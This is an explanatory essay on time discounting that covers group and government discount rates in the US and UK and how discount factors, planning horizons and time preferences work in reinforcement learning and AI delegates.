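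Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. About three quarters of these "social planners" were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% made time-consistent choices by the researchers' definition. Roughly a third chose as if adding up everyone's welfare.

### Consistency with shifting weights

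In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) accept the mathematics but not the conclusion that group decisions must be inconsistent. They distinguish three properties of a planner's preferences.

*Time consistency* means that the planner still wants to carry out the plan she judged best when the time comes. *Time invariance* means that she ranks future options by the same rule whatever the date, so in 2076 she would treat a ten-year delay as she does in 2026. *Stationarity* means that if she prefers one stream to another on a given date, she also prefers it on that date when both are delayed by a year. Any two of these properties imply the third.

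Work by Koopmans in the 1960s implies that a planner who gives weight to people with different discount rates can't have stationary preferences. She therefore has to give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes invariance, so their theorem doesn't cover a planner who keeps consistency but drops invariance.

Millner and Heal show how to do that. Each year, the planner multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor, then rescales the weights to add up to one. In the example with two experts, the patient one starts with half the weight, and by year 50 he has 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.030), or about 95%. With these weights, the 130 due in year 60 is worth about 115 in year 50, so the planner waits for it, as she had planned.

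But by year 100, the impatient expert has less than 0.3% of the weight. The planner who started with a fair compromise ends up following the patient expert on almost everything, so the procedure eventually comes close to the dictatorship in the theorem.

Whether this is fair depends on who the people are. Millner and Heal imagine identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A consistent planner divides the money equally and doesn't intervene again. A time-invariant planner also divides it equally, but returns ten years later, when Ada has spent most of her share, and divides what is left equally again. Bertha loses part of her savings because her sister was extravagant. Most people would side with the first planner. It is fair for Ada to have less at seventy because she consumed more in her sixties.

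They also find support in a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues. The households did not behave as though they had one fixed discount rate and fixed weights, but many fit a model in which the weights shift as consistency requires.

Climate policy differs because the impatient people of 2076 will not be the people who got their way in 2026. Millner and Heal compare it to a country that finds a huge oil deposit and has to decide in every generation how much to extract. Its citizens disagree about how high the discount rate between generations should be. Each generation will probably restart the argument, without giving anyone less weight because of what earlier citizens consumed. Millner and Heal therefore think time invariance describes such decisions better, though they don't claim it is morally right. A country that decides this way should expect later generations to change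 its long-term plans.

Feng and Ke's planner discounts at a constant rate, and the theorem does not apply to her for a different reason. She has to respect only the preferences that all generations share, so she will sometimes overrule the living even when they all agree.

### An artificial agent with several objectives

Computer scientists face the same problem when they build one system to serve several people. In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent learns to choose actions that earn as much total reward as possible. It multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, usually between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. In the standard set-up, the reward is also *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the present situation and action.

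In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) asks whether one agent can combine several objectives that have different discount factors. For instance, a household robot might serve Alice and her husband Bob, who may not be equally patient. Pitis requires that the combined preferences be coherent under uncertainty and time-consistent, and that the agent be indifferent between two plans that are equally good under every objective. The method must also work for any set of objectives without ignoring any of them.

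No agent with fixed weights and Markovian rewards can meet these conditions if the two objectives have different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, an agent that satisfies coherence and indifference must add up the objectives with fixed weights, w₁ and w₂. Time consistency then requires w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ, where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Neither weight is zero, so γ₁ and γ₂ must be equal.

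Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever, so the agent plays. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same numbers and plays again. It keeps playing at every step, which is the worst of the four plans.

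Pitis's solution is the same as Millner and Heal's. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor. After one round of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 for the play plus 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 for the work, or 2.68, so the agent starts working. It has to store one extra number per objective to track how far that objective's weight has changed. The reward is no longer Markovian because it now depends on the past.

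This repair is easy to program, but it doesn't determine the agent's own discount factor. Pitis mentions several ways to set it, such as using the highest individual factor, and warns that the choice is "a normative question". He also points out that the difficulty would disappear if there were an objectively correct time preference to impose on every objective. Specialists have argued about δ for nearly a century without agreeing on one. Designers can also avoid the inconsistency by giving every objective the same discount factor, but this ignores the disagreement.

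Perfect consistency may not be desirable, because it lets whoever sets the first weights control all later decisions. Pitis suggests that the agent should gradually forget the old weights. In one of his examples, the people it serves come, over the first ten steps, to value an occasional break. An agent that never forgets plays once and then works forever, which scores 3.200 by the original preferences. An agent that keeps 90% of the old weighting at each step plays once, works for 14 steps and then takes a break every tenth step. It scores 3.105 by the same measure, only about 3% lower, and later decision-makers get their breaks. An agent that forgets at once scores 2.635.

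Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, instead describe an AI system that satisfies different people at different times. Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes and tries to choose everyone's favourite often enough. It too needs a memory of past choices. Taking turns works well for decisions that recur every week, but is less useful for a reservoir or a power station, where one early decision can commit everybody for decades.

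## How have governments chosen their discount rates?

Officials who appraise a railway or a limit on pollution need a discount rate even when experts disagree about what it should be. The American government has mostly based its rates on market returns. The British government did the same until 2003, and has since calculated its rate with the Ramsey rule.

### Where America's 3% and 7% came from

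The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, tells American agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations. It first recommended a discount rate of 10% after inflation and lowered this to 7% in 1992, according to *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026). Cordes, an economist, was one of eight people who reviewed a later revision of this guidance for OMB. In 2003 OMB issued Circular A-4, which required agencies to do their calculations twice, at 3% and at 7%.

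OMB based both figures on market returns. The 7% rate was an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, and OMB intended it for regulations that displace investment. The 3% rate, intended for regulations that mainly reduce consumption, was roughly what long-term government bonds had paid after inflation over the previous thirty years.

Suppose a regulation costs $100 million now and prevents $1 billion of damage in fifty years. The benefit is worth $228 million today at a 3% discount rate but only $34 million at 7%, so it exceeds the cost only at 3%. Officials then have to decide which result to act on. For effects on later generations, the circular allowed an extra calculation at a lower but positive rate.

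### The move to 2% and back

OMB's 2023 draft proposed a default rate of 1.7%, and the final version raised it to 2%. Bond returns had fallen since 2003, so the drop from 3% to 2% came largely from applying the old method to newer data.

When OMB dropped the 7% rate, it wanted agencies to account for displaced investment by adjusting the cost of a regulation instead of raising the discount rate, which economists call the *shadow price of capital* approach. Suppose each dollar of lost investment would have given people consumption with a present value of $1.20, and $40 million of a $100 million cost comes out of investment. The agency counts the cost as $60 million plus $48 million, or $108 million, and discounts everything at the lower rate. For distant benefits, this gives a very different answer from discounting at 7%, which treats the displaced capital as though people would have reinvested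 all its returns until the benefit arrived. Cordes accepts that the approach is conceptually correct when taxes create a gap between the return on capital and what savers receive, but he doubts that agencies would apply it consistently.

Cordes also thought that the 1.7% suggested more precision than anyone has, and that central banks had deliberately held bond yields down for part of the period OMB used, through *quantitative easing* (buying government debt on a large scale). He suggested a default of about 3%, with 2% as a low alternative and 4% or 5% as a high one. His complaint about central banks is reasonable, but OMB can't work out from it what yields would have been without the purchases, and he offers no calculation for his 3%.

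In January 2025 the new Trump administration rescinded the revision and returned to the 2003 circular, under which agencies had to use rates of both 3% and 7%. A million dollars of harm a century away, valued at $138,000 under the revision's 2% default, was now valued at $52,000 at 3% and about $1,200 at 7%. The 3% rate was based on bond returns from before 2003.

### Whose damage counts in the social cost of carbon

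The official American social cost of carbon changed by much more than the discount rate alone would explain, because administrations also disagreed about whether to count damage outside the United States. The table gives approximate official estimates for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. EPA stands for the Environmental Protection Agency.

| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Cost per tonne |
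|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | United States | 7% | $1 |
| First Trump administration | United States | 3% | $7 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Whole world | 3% | $51 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Whole world | 2.5% | $76 |
| EPA, 2023 | Whole world | 2.5% | $120 |
| EPA, 2023 | Whole world | 2% | $190 |

At a 3% discount rate, counting only damage to the United States cuts the estimate from $51 to $7. Raising the rate to 7% then cuts it to $1. Each change divides the estimate by about seven, and together they divide it by about fifty.

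The EPA's 2023 estimate used newer models of the climate and of the damage from climate change. At a discount rate of 2.5%, the update raised the social cost of carbon from $76 to $120, though part of that increase came from a change in how the EPA discounted when growth was uncertain. Lowering the rate to 2% raised the cost by a similar proportion, to $190. Fifteen years of research on climate damage therefore made about as much difference as half a percentage point on the discount rate, and far less than the decision to leave out damage in other countries.

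Whether to count foreigners is a separate question from how much to discount the future. Someone could give every future generation of Americans full weight and people elsewhere none. The 2003 circular tells agencies to focus on American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. Cordes suggests asking what Americans would pay to prevent harm to people abroad. Research indicates that they would pay something, though perhaps less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit. If they valued a dollar of damage abroad at 25 cents, the $7 estimate would rise to $18.

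### From a low number to no number

On returning to office, President Trump ordered an end to the uniform federal estimate and disbanded the group of agencies that produced it. In May 2025 Clark, the acting head of OMB's regulatory office, told agencies how to carry out the order. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025) instructs them to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. They should leave out effects abroad unless they have to analyse them. Clark expected the cases that still needed a money value for emissions to be "few to none". In those cases, agencies should follow the 2003 circular on discount rates and on domestic and international effects.

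Clark argues that even an agency that has to estimate the *quantity* of emissions should not normally put a price on the damage. He thinks the uncertainties are too great, including those about future growth, population, technology and the right discount rate. He also argues that comparing a doubtful dollar figure with firmer costs would mislead the public.

The worry about false precision is fair, but agencies could address it by publishing a range. Leaving the damage out gives the same total as valuing it at zero, which is a more extreme assumption than any estimate in the table. Uncertainty about the discount rate also affects every other regulation with distant benefits, so it can't by itself justify treating the climate differently.

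This guidance was in place in February 2026, when the EPA repealed its *endangerment finding*, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. An analyst who follows Clark's instructions counts the savings from dropping those limits in dollars but puts no dollar value on the extra warming, so the choice between 2% and 7% makes no difference to the climate side of the calculation.

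### How Britain built its 3.5%

Britain's official guidance on appraising public projects is the Treasury's *Green Book*. Until 2003 its discount rate, by then 6%, represented what money would have earned if the government had left it in the private sector. The Treasury then switched to a rate based on society's time preference, with these parts:

0.5% pure time preference + 1% catastrophic and other risk + (1 × 2%) growth = 3.5%

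HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) also sets out the lower rates for distant years, which are 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Each rate applies only to its own years, so an official valuing harm in year 100 discounts it at 2.5% back to year 75, at 3.0% back to year 30, and at 3.5% back to today. A million pounds of harm in year 100 is then worth about £51,000 today. At the old rate of 6%, it would have been worth less than £3,000. In 2003 the Treasury therefore multiplied the weight of harm a century away by about seventeen, mainly by changing its method.

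### What Freeman and Groom recommended

By 2025 several organisations had complained that the discount rate made large, long-lived schemes look worse than they were. The Treasury asked Freeman and Groom to review it, and on 30 June 2026 they recommended a rate of 3% for the first thirty years. The next table shows how they got from 3.5% to 3%.

| Change | Effect on the rate | Running total | Main grounds |
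|---|---|---|---|
| Growth cut from 2% to 1.5% | −0.5 | 3.0% | Official forecasts and 50 years of British data |
| η (the Treasury's μ) raised from 1 to 1.25 | +0.375 | 3.375% | Estimates between 1 and 1.5, and a wish to treat inequality consistently |
| Allowance for rare economic disasters | −0.5 | 2.875% | People's need for savings in a deep slump |
| Safe part of the rate rounded from 1.875% to 2% | +0.125 | 3.0% | Bond yields, survey answers and foreign guidelines |

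They left pure time preference at 0.5% and the risk allowance at 1%.

The growth figure has the clearest empirical support. The old 2% came from the average between 1949 and 1999, and revising it would on its own have lowered the discount rate to 3%. The other changes cancel out.

Raising η involves both evidence and ethics. The Treasury already used an η of 1.3 when comparing rich and poor people alive today, but only 1 when comparing generations. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both, "for simplicity". Someone with half the average income then gets about 2.4 times the weight of someone with the average income. But a government might reasonably object more to inequality among its current citizens than to inequality between them and their richer grandchildren, so using one value for both is also a moral choice.

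They consider only 0% and 0.5% plausible values for δ. Under some views of welfare, δ must be zero, and fairness between generations should be discussed separately. Other views allow a positive value, but good estimates of it are scarce. They keep 0.5% based on the available evidence and expert opinion.

Under the Treasury's existing guidance, officials repeat the calculation with δ set to zero for very long projects. Freeman and Groom would stop this, because they think a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of welfare. Ministers would instead see the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, which show when the effects arrive but not how much the present value depends on δ. At the recommended rates, a million pounds of harm a century from now has a present value of about £78,000. Setting δ to zero would raise this by 63%, to about £127,000, a larger increase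 than the 53% from all the recommended changes together.

### A risk allowance with a new meaning

Freeman and Groom kept the 1% for risk but justified it differently. The Treasury had included the chances of human extinction, individual death and a project becoming obsolete, without saying how much of the 1% each accounted for. Freeman and Groom would treat the 1% as a risk premium for the average public project, include obsolescence in the forecast of a project's benefits, and leave individual mortality out of the calculation.

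Their evidence on the size of the premium varies widely. A model based on social welfare supports about 0.5%. Returns on British shares imply about 1.9%, after a reduction because public projects are less risky and the government faces fewer taxes and other frictions than private investors. They chose 1%, which is close to the survey answers. Using the welfare model alone would have made the overall rate 2.5%, and using the market evidence alone, 3.9%. The weight given to each source therefore mattered more than the correction for slower growth.

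The agreement about the safe rate also depends partly on timing. In June 2026, inflation-protected British government bonds yielded between 1.7% and 2.2%, close to the reviewers' Ramsey estimate of 1.875%. The gap was large in earlier years. Freeman and Groom blame this partly on quantitative easing, as Cordes does in the American case. They may be right to disregard those years, but deciding which market prices to trust takes judgement too.

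Projects that protect society in a disaster, such as pandemic preparations and defences against the largest terrorist attacks, would get a premium of −0.5%, for a total rate of 1.5%. Departments would need the Treasury's permission to use this rate. Under the schedule for these projects, a million pounds of expected benefit a century away is worth about £339,000, over four times the ordinary value. Weitzman's insurance argument for cutting emissions uses the same reasoning.

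### Lower rates for distant years

Freeman and Groom kept the declining rate but made the decline gentler. They recommend 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. They based these steps on British consumption from 1830 to 2025, whereas the Treasury had based its existing ones on old models and American interest rates.

Ordinary fluctuations in that record are too small and brief to justify much of a decline in the discount rate. The case for a decline depends on the possibility that growth settles at a much lower level for generations. Suppose growth will be either 0.5% or 2.5% a year forever, with equal probability. With δ at 0.5% and η at 1.25, the two discount rates are about 1.1% and 3.6%. Averaging the two 100-year discount factors gives an equivalent rate of 1.7%, compared with 2.4% if growth were certain to be 1.5%.

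Freeman and Groom would not use a standard schedule of discount rates beyond 125 years, because small errors in the rate have very large effects over that time. For such long periods, and for projects big enough to alter the economy's growth, they recommend directly analyzing who gains and who loses.

### Health and the environment

Under the review's proposals, the Treasury would drop its separate 1.5% rate for health. Officials would instead convert health benefits into money, let their value rise over time, and apply the ordinary rate. If that value rises by 2% a year, discounting at 3.5% has almost the same effect as the 1.5% health rate. At the new 3% rate, 2% growth gives an effective health rate of about 1%, while 1.5% growth would keep it near 1.5%. Freeman and Groom accept 2% as a possible default but want the Treasury to measure how much more people pay for health as they get richer.

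HM Treasury's *Environmental Discount Rate Review* (2021) rejected a lower discount rate for environmental goods because it would be an imprecise way to allow for their growing scarcity and the difficulty of replacing them. The Treasury preferred to raise the prices of those goods over the life of a project. Freeman and Groom endorsed this conclusion in 2026 and recommended that the value of ecosystem services normally rise as fast as incomes.

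This resembles Sterner and Persson's approach, but the default favours the environment less than their assumptions do. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year and the environment stays as it is, the default matches a σ of 1 in their formula. With their σ of 0.5, environmental prices would rise by 3% a year and cancel the whole discount for the first thirty years. A service worth £1 million a year today would still count for about £1 million in year 30, compared with £644,000 under the default. Including scarcity in prices makes it easier to see, but somebody still has to estimate how replaceable nature is. Where an environmental good has no substitute, the reviewers want it priced separately, for example at the cost of meeting a legal biodiversity target.

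### What the Treasury accepted

Ministers cut the headline discount rate to 3% and promised to review it every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

Keir Starmer's government commissioned the review in December 2025, and Andy Burnham replaced him in July 2026. The Business Times (2026) reported in *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* that Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, presented the new administration's first Budget on 28 October. Healey confirmed the cut in that Budget. But both leaders are Labour, so this was a weak test of whether the reform could survive a change of governing party. The old 3.5% rate is better evidence of stability, since Labour introduced it and Conservative-led governments kept it from 2010 to 2024.

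### How much did evidence matter?

Both governments changed their rates in response to new evidence, but slowly. The American government kept its 3% rate for twenty years before updating the bond data behind it. In 2026 the British Treasury still assumed 2% growth, the figure in its 2003 guidance, although growth had been slower for decades. Freeman, Groom and Michael Spackman examined every part of the formula in a 2018 review, and the Treasury kept its 3.5% rate. Complaints about the treatment of long-term schemes eventually led to another review, which changed the rate.

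Changes of government had a much larger effect in the United States. The Trump administration undid the 2023 revision within days of taking office, and by May 2025 it had stopped most agencies from pricing carbon damage. Research on the climate or on interest rates cannot explain such a large change in so short a time. The earlier increase was partly political too, since the Biden administration chose to count damage worldwide and to drop the 7% rate. The bond data supported replacing the 3% rate with a lower one, but could not settle either of those choices.

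The five-year reviews should make it harder for Britain's growth figure to go out of date again. With η at 1.25, a fall in expected growth from 1.5% to 1% would lower the calculated rate by about 0.6 percentage points. Freeman and Groom also want an earlier review if growth forecasts change substantially, or if yields on inflation-protected government bonds stay negative for a sustained period.

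## What does patience mean in an AI system?

A British official can look up the discount rate she has to use. An AI system may contain no such number, or it may contain one that has little to do with how it treats next year and next century. People who talk about an AI system's patience or time preference may mean any of these:

- the *discount factor* γ, which a developer sets when training the system by reinforcement learning
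- the *planning horizon*, or how far ahead the system works out the consequences of its actions
- the trade-off between earlier and later outcomes that shows in the system's choices or advice

An AI system can be patient in one sense but not in another. Suppose a university asks an AI delegate to manage its endowment. The developer may have trained the system with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, and the system may forecast returns only ten years ahead. It may still recommend a spending rule that protects the university's income for centuries, because it learned that rule from textbooks.

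### What the discount factor is for

An agent in reinforcement learning tries to maximize a discounted sum of rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, which comes to

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ the reward for the step after that, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

Economists debate δ as a judgment about what matters, but engineers often have other reasons for discounting. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) separates discounting that is part of the problem from "artificial" discounting that is part of the solution method. The first kind applies when later rewards really are worth less, or when something outside the agent's control may end the task. Engineers add the second kind because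 it makes the problem easier to solve.

Discounting keeps sums finite, which avoids the trouble planners have in ranking endless futures. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 unit per step forever has a discounted total of 100, and one that earns 2 has a total of 200. Discounting also helps some standard algorithms settle on an answer. They start with a guess at how good each situation is and revise it repeatedly, and each revision cuts the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

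Discounting also reduces noise. When a warehouse robot picks up a box, its grip strongly affects the next few seconds, but what happens an hour later depends mostly on other things. If the robot gives later rewards full weight, it has to separate the effect of its grip from an hour of chance events. Discounting removes much of this noise, but it also makes the robot underweight real long-term effects, such as gradual motor wear from its grip.

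Finally, γ can stand for the chance that the task ends. If the task has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, an agent that maximizes its expected total reward behaves exactly as though it had a γ of 0.99 and the task never stopped. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ may misrepresent the risk if the agent's own actions affect when the task ends. Stern's allowance for extinction works the same way and has the same weakness.

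A γ that is too low can produce absurd behaviour. For example, a robot might receive a penalty of 1 for each step it circles a corridor, but be able to end the task at any time by taking a penalty of 15 to reach its goal. The total penalty for circling forever is infinite without discounting but only 10 with γ at 0.9, so the robot keeps circling. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) grants that a careful choice of γ could prevent this kind of failure, but calls discounting a problematic heuristic and points to alternatives, such as maximizing the average reward per step.

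A γ close to 1 makes learning slower, so developers have a practical reason to keep it lower. The exact value often makes no difference to what the trained agent does. If the only choice is between 10 units now and 12 units ten steps later, an agent with any γ above about 0.982 will wait. If the 12 units are a hundred steps away, the threshold rises to about 0.998. Agents with γ at 0.99 and 0.999 would therefore both wait in the first task, but only the agent with γ at 0.999 would wait in the second.

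### A rate without a calendar

γ applies to steps, and a step can be any length. The table shows what a γ of 0.99 means for steps of different lengths.

| Length of a step | Weight of a reward one year away | Equivalent yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 99% | 1.0% |
| One month | 89% | 12.8% |
| One day | 2.6% | about 3,800% |

An agent that makes yearly decisions with this γ is more patient than Nordhaus's planner, while one that makes daily decisions gives little weight to rewards a year away. Robots make decisions much more often. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a γ of about 0.98 for a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds amounts to 0.5 per second. Although 0.98 looks patient, a reward loses half its weight with every second of delay.

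Engineers who care about real time can choose the time span first and work out γ from it. A common rule of thumb says that an agent takes about 1/(1 − γ) steps into account, or 100 steps with γ at 0.99. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which is about controlling a rotating detonation engine, uses the rule in reverse. In one set-up the controller acts every 10 units of time and should look about 100 units ahead, which gives a γ of 0.9. If it acted every unit of time instead, the same span would require 0.99. (The rule is rough. With γ at 0.99 and equal rewards at every step, 37% of the total weight lies beyond the first hundred steps.)

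For an agent that takes daily steps, Stern's δ of 0.1% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.999997, and Nordhaus's 1.5% to about 0.99996. The two values of γ first differ in the fifth decimal place. A developer who tried 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 and kept whichever trained best would not get close to either one, since even 0.999 a day means a discount rate of about 44% a year.

The choice of γ also depends on what the reward measures. If the reward measures welfare, γ corresponds to δ, but if it measures money, γ has to reflect the whole social discount rate. A developer who copied Stern's 0.1%, which is a value for δ, into a system that counts dollars would be confusing δ with the social discount rate.

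### How far ahead a system plans

Researchers often treat γ and the planning horizon as the same thing, because a low γ makes distant rewards irrelevant. But a system can also ignore all rewards after a certain step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes one version, "bounded planning", in which the agent gives full weight to every reward up to that step.

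A delegate can have a limited planning horizon without caring less about the future. A delegate that plans a power grid might ignore the 2060s because it has no usable forecast for them, or because working through the possibilities would take too much computing time. Better forecasts or more computing power could fix that, but they wouldn't help if the delegate could already forecast the 2060s well and gave them almost no weight.

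An agent whose horizon keeps moving can also postpone a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. It waits one step, planning to take the 2/3, but then waits again because the following step offers 3/4, and it never collects anything. A longer horizon doesn't help, because an agent that looked a hundred steps ahead would always plan to collect at the hundredth. An agent that discounts by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step would wait two steps and take the 3/4.

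Lattimore and Hutter show that a fixed end date avoids the problem. If a university tells its delegate in 2026 to maximize the value of the endowment in 2036, the delegate can make a plan and keep to it. If the university instead tells it each year to maximize the value ten years later, the delegate may always have a reason to postpone spending. Game-playing programs nevertheless often use fixed-depth search, and Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely does serious harm because few games have rewards arranged like this.

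### Why γ does not fix a language model's advice

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. When developers use reinforcement learning to improve its answers, they often treat each token as a step and give a reward for the finished answer. Any discounting then applies over the steps taken to write the answer, not over the years the answer is about.

Suppose a user asks whether to spend a bonus or put it into her pension. In training, raters give a score of 1 to an answer that recommends saving and 0.6 to one that recommends spending. Both answers are 200 tokens long. With γ at 0.99 per token, the scores discounted to the first token are 0.134 and 0.080. Both shrink by the same proportion, so the model still learns to recommend saving, even though the pension pays out in thirty years. If the raters had preferred the other answer, the model would have learned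 to recommend spending, even with γ at 1.

γ could still affect the advice by accident. If the answer in favour of saving took 400 tokens, its discounted score would be only 0.018, and training would favour the shorter answer. That is impatience about the length of the text, and it would favour saving just as strongly if the case for saving were the shorter one.

The link is more direct if developers train a model in a simulation where time passes. If a model runs a simulated business in monthly steps, with profit as its reward and a γ of 0.99, it will learn to discount profits by 12.8% a year. Researchers would have to test whether it would discount in the same way when asked about somebody's pension or blood pressure.

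A model's advice about money may reflect only the market interest rate, as a saver's choices do. To learn how a model trades off earlier and later outcomes, researchers have to offer it choices about health or welfare as well as money, and work out the discount rate its answers imply.

### An AI agent in government

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, imagine an autonomous agent that sets things like tax rates and public spending. They want a mathematical guarantee, before anyone gives it power, that it will serve the public. They define an agent as aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximize "expected future discounted social welfare".

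The paper calculates social welfare at one moment by combining everyone's utility into a single number. It lists conditions that a reasonable method should meet, and considers a family of formulas that runs from an average to the welfare of the worst-off person. The definition then multiplies welfare by γ for each step of delay. The paper explains this discounting in one sentence, as a model of humans' preference for immediate reward.

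γ applies here to welfare, so it plays the part of δ. As Gollier and Hammitt argued, people's impatience about their own lives gives a government no reason to count later people's welfare for less. Yet an agent that gave later welfare its full weight would be misaligned by this definition. The model also assumes that the members of society stay the same over time, so it has no later generations whose interests might conflict with those of the living.

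Mathematically, γ must be below 1, since otherwise total welfare could be infinite. But any value below 1 is enough, just as any positive δ satisfies the theorems about endless futures. Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave the value open. They mention a γ close to 1 as a limitation only because it makes their results on computing requirements worse.

Those requirements give a designer a strong incentive to choose a low γ. The agent relies on a model of how society responds to its actions, and the guarantee holds only if the model's error stays below a limit proportional to (1 − γ)⁶. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the permitted error by a factor of a million, or ten thousand if the designer accepts a welfare loss that grows in proportion to total welfare. A higher γ also requires the agent to look further ahead, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer set how far with a separate number, H.

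The same problem affects their weaker standard of safety, which aims to keep society out of states from which no policy could achieve a chosen minimum of discounted welfare. Suppose a step is a year, γ is 0.95, and welfare is 1 unit a year, so the discounted total is 20. An action that makes society collapse after 100 years lowers the total only to 19.88, so it would pass as safe if the minimum were 19. With γ at 0.999, the same collapse would remove about 90% of the total.

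### Learning what a person wants from what she does

A designer could try to avoid choosing an AI delegate's goals by having it learn them from its principal's behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes a person's actions and infers the rewards that would explain them. To do this, it needs to know or estimate how much the person discounts the future.

Suppose a woman turns down a treatment that would reduce her comfort by 10 units today and improve her health in ten years. If she discounts her own future at 1% a year, the improvement must be worth less than about 11 units to her when it arrives. If she discounts it at 10%, the improvement could be worth almost 26. An AI delegate that wrongly assumes 1% will conclude that she cares little about her health. It may then advise her against a different treatment that she would want and that would help her immediately.

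Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give an example from intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. The doctors may share a goal but differ in how much weight they give to immediate changes in the patient's condition. Yao and colleagues prove that assuming the wrong discount factors in one common method leaves either no reward function that explains what the experts do, or exactly one (up to a constant), which may be wrong. The second result is more dangerous because the designer cannot detect the mistake from the fit.

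*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for a certain class of problems, an algorithm can recover the reward up to a constant if it has data on people pursuing the same reward with two different discount factors. But the algorithm has to be given those factors. Yao and colleagues try to learn them together with the reward, and find that with more than two experts only a small range of discount factors usually fits. Their method assumes that all the experts want the same thing, which is more plausible for doctors on one ward than for citizens with different values.

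People also tend not to discount at a constant rate. *Hyperbolic discounting* fits many experiments better. It gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so a day's delay matters more today than it would a year from now. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership now (−1), exercise in the next period (−16) and enjoy the benefit in the period after that (+30). With k at 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so she joins. When the time comes to exercise, doing so is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she doesn't.

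Her first decision suggests that she should exercise and her second that she shouldn't, so it isn't clear what she really wants. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in this way, their behaviour alone generally can't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the right policy, even with unlimited data.

A designer therefore has to bring in an assumption from outside. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to building systems that owe their users a legal duty of loyalty and care, Benthall and Shekman (2023) include a checklist item asking designers how much they discount future rewards. They also suggest that a system could learn a person's rewards using one level of patience and then advise her as though she were more patient. The discount rate that best explains her past behaviour is a factual estimate, even if a shaky one, but choosing a different rate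 to advise her means deciding what is good for her.

### Would an AI system keep to its own plans?

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most things that people can, would be time-inconsistent under most utility functions. Theorists often assume that a rational AGI would be time-consistent. In the paper's example, an agent values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its size. On Monday it considers a choice it will face on Tuesday, between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. It values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so it takes the 16.

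The economists' definition of rationality allows time-inconsistent preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy think an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably from its training would "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because almost every way of discounting is. If the utility function came from human preferences, the AGI could inherit our inconsistency. Pitis showed that an agent that combines several consistent people's preferences can also be inconsistent.

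The mathematical part of the argument is sound for agents whose discounting depends only on the length of the delay. Among those, only agents that discount at a constant rate are consistent, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. But the step to "almost certainly" is weak. Training doesn't pick a utility function at random from all possible ones, so the fact that most are inconsistent is little evidence of which one a system will end up with. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose discounting is nearly consistent loses little by changing its mind, so an AGI could be inconsistent in theory and still carry out most of its plans.

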